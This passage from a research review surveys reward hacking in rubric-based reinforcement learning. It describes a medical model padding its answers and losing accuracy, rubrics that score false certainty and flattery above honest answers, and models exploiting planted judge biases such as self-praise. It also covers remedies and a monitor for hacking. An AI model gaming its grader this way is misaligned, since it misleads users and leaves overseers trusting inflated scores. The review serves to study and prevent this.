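The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately, so Mahmoud and colleagues could test whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer. The same three panel models compared answers from the final medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the model before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they couldn't see it.

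The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. These criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points out of 100 to the average score. Their success at avoiding faults fell by 2 percentage points, which lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers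 contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the mistakes lowered the score very little.

It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader. Giving more weight to faults isn't enough. In the interview rubric, the fault has 40% of the weight, but padding still raises the score because no criterion mentions it. A penalty of −3 for advice that doesn't address the user's problem would put the short reply ahead, at 11/13 = 0.85 against 10/13 = 0.77. But the developer has to think of that penalty, and training may then produce a different fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

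It is unclear how much worse the trained model really was. The judges without a rubric still had instructions to watch for padding and count false claims, the same faults the rubrics neglected. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight depends on avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown that the missing penalties and the worse answers occurred together, but not that the missing penalties caused the worse answers.

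This model had improved by about 10 points on HealthBench. A rubric-based test can have the same gaps as the training rubrics, so a good result doesn't rule out this problem. Doctors comparing the two sets of answers without a rubric would provide better evidence.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A rubric can also give marks for the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user asks for a single probability, to one decimal place and with no hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence on hospital patients, so the honest answer is that the documents give no such probability.

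Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave 15 points for a number with one decimal place, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%. The reason given for 0.0% was that no trials meant no chance of an effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

To test other rubrics, the researchers gave each one to Claude Opus 5 and asked for the highest-scoring answer it could write. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one while making a claim the evidence didn't support. Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a prepared list of what the evidence did and didn't support never failed on those 45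 tasks.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. The failure rate on the 45 hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

The failure rate depends heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, Qin and colleagues got a rate of 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. All three agreed on the 15 failures that Opus 5 found, so the problem is real, though its size is unclear. Unlike the attacker, a policy in training can't read the rubric, but it can discover the same answers by trial and error.

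People in conversation often ask for certainty that the evidence doesn't support. If the user who failed the interview asks, "I was the best candidate, wasn't I?", the assistant can't know. A rubric that rewards firm reassurance would score a flattering reply above an honest one, even if the judge applied it perfectly.

### What each remedy repairs

A stronger judge makes fewer errors, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. It also costs more per judgement, and a training run needs one for every sampled answer. Several recent methods are designed to get better results from an affordable judge or an imperfect rubric.

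*Leaving out criteria at random.* *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion. All the answers to a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. In the interview example, if the criterion about suggestions is left out, the short reply and the padded reply both score 8/8, so padding doesn't raise the score at that step.

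They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress on different test questions. These are the results for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Share of criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
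| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training (averaged over steps 400 to 600), the method raised scores by up to 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of science questions, and by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard across the model sizes tested. The best scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the later decline. A developer who regularly checked the model with a strong judge might do nearly as well by stopping training earlier.

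Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weakens random omission. If two criteria ask for almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the late scores in both subjects at every model size. Neither version adds a missing penalty or corrects a judging error.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method meant to fill gaps in a rubric before training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer gets full marks for naming Paris as the capital of France even though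 it places the city in Asia, so the revised rubric also checks the location.

The researchers measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score. RubricArmor averaged 77.1% over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer, the average was 71.7%. The number of criteria per rubric barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

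They then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. RubricArmor is the most direct of the remedies for gaps in a rubric, but it can fix only faults that the quality judge detects. For the padded interview reply, that judge would have to detect that two harmless tips make the reply worse.

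Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they know exactly how the judge is biased. They add 0.5 to the normal score whenever an answer has some irrelevant feature (particular words, a particular format, or phrases of blessing or self-praise). This lets them see when the model starts to exploit the bonus during training.

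Models did so in six of eight training runs. This began at step 68 for blessings in medical answers, but not until step 478 for self-praise in a task about following instructions. Models picked up a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. Training on medical questions raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 with the normal judge, but lowered it to 36.1 with the judge that favoured self-praise.

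The same researchers built RHDA, an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. Its best version compared early answers with later ones and detected the hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs. RHDA doesn't correct the hacking it finds, and nobody has shown that it works as well when a judge has several overlapping biases, as real judges do.

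Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. It stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score gave developers no reason to stop. Developers can use this measure to detect when training has stopped helping by the rubric's standards, but not to check whether those standards are right.

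| Method | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Judging errors | Gaps in the rubric |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on single criteria | Missing criteria, judging errors |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Faults its quality judge can't see |
| RHDA | Late discovery of hacking | The repair itself |

### From medical answers to friendly conversation

The three judging errors probably also occur when a language model judges conversation, because they concern how the model compares a text with a requirement, and their proportions hardly differed between medicine and science. The bias towards including more content probably occurs there too, and its effects could be worse in a chat, where a long reply can be unwelcome even if everything in it is true.

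The CHERRL results also suggest that if a judge gives too much credit to warm phrases, a model is likely to learn this early, since such phrases often appear in good supportive replies. A developer might not notice, because the training was meant to produce more warmth.

The improvements are less likely to carry over fully to conversation. Gunjal's best AI-written rubrics relied on reference answers, but there is no single reference answer for replying to someone who failed an interview. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, leaving out half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success on medical criteria about taking context into account from 31.3% to 44.0%. Its success on communication criteria rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. RubricArmor led its competitors by 5.6 points on one set of mathematics questions, but by only 0.4 points on one set of chat comparisons, and it trailed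 the best competitor by 0.3 points on another chat set.

AI judges can still handle part of the task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared language models with experts and crowdworkers. The models were generally reliable where the experts agreed, and more reliable than the crowdworkers. Experts agreed more about clear, observable behaviour than about subjective qualities. An AI judge can therefore probably tell whether a reply asks a question, but is less dependable at judging whether it would make the user feel understood. If developers keep only the criteria that judges mark reliably, their rubric may end up rewarding the visible signs of empathy.

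The criteria for scoring a conversation also need to change as it goes on. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the right aim can differ from one turn to the next, while most training methods keep their reward specifications largely fixed. Asking what happened is a good response to the news about the interview, but not after the user has explained it twice. The paper's method, CARE, adapts the reward to the state of the dialogue, as SocialRL does by writing new criteria for each turn.

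A developer can also tell the judge to penalise padding. *FACES* (2026), a method for emotional support conversations, prompts its judge to penalise long, repetitive or formulaic replies. The judge marks the reply from 1 to 5 on how well it understands the user's situation, chooses a support strategy and responds. But the judge is also told to consider how closely the reply matches a reference, so a good reply that takes a different approach may lose marks.

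For a friendly conversation, a rubric seems most useful for catching narrow faults that a judge can check against the transcript, such as inventing a reason for the employer's decision or ignoring a direct question. The judge can't tell from the transcript whether the next interview went better, however the criteria are worded.
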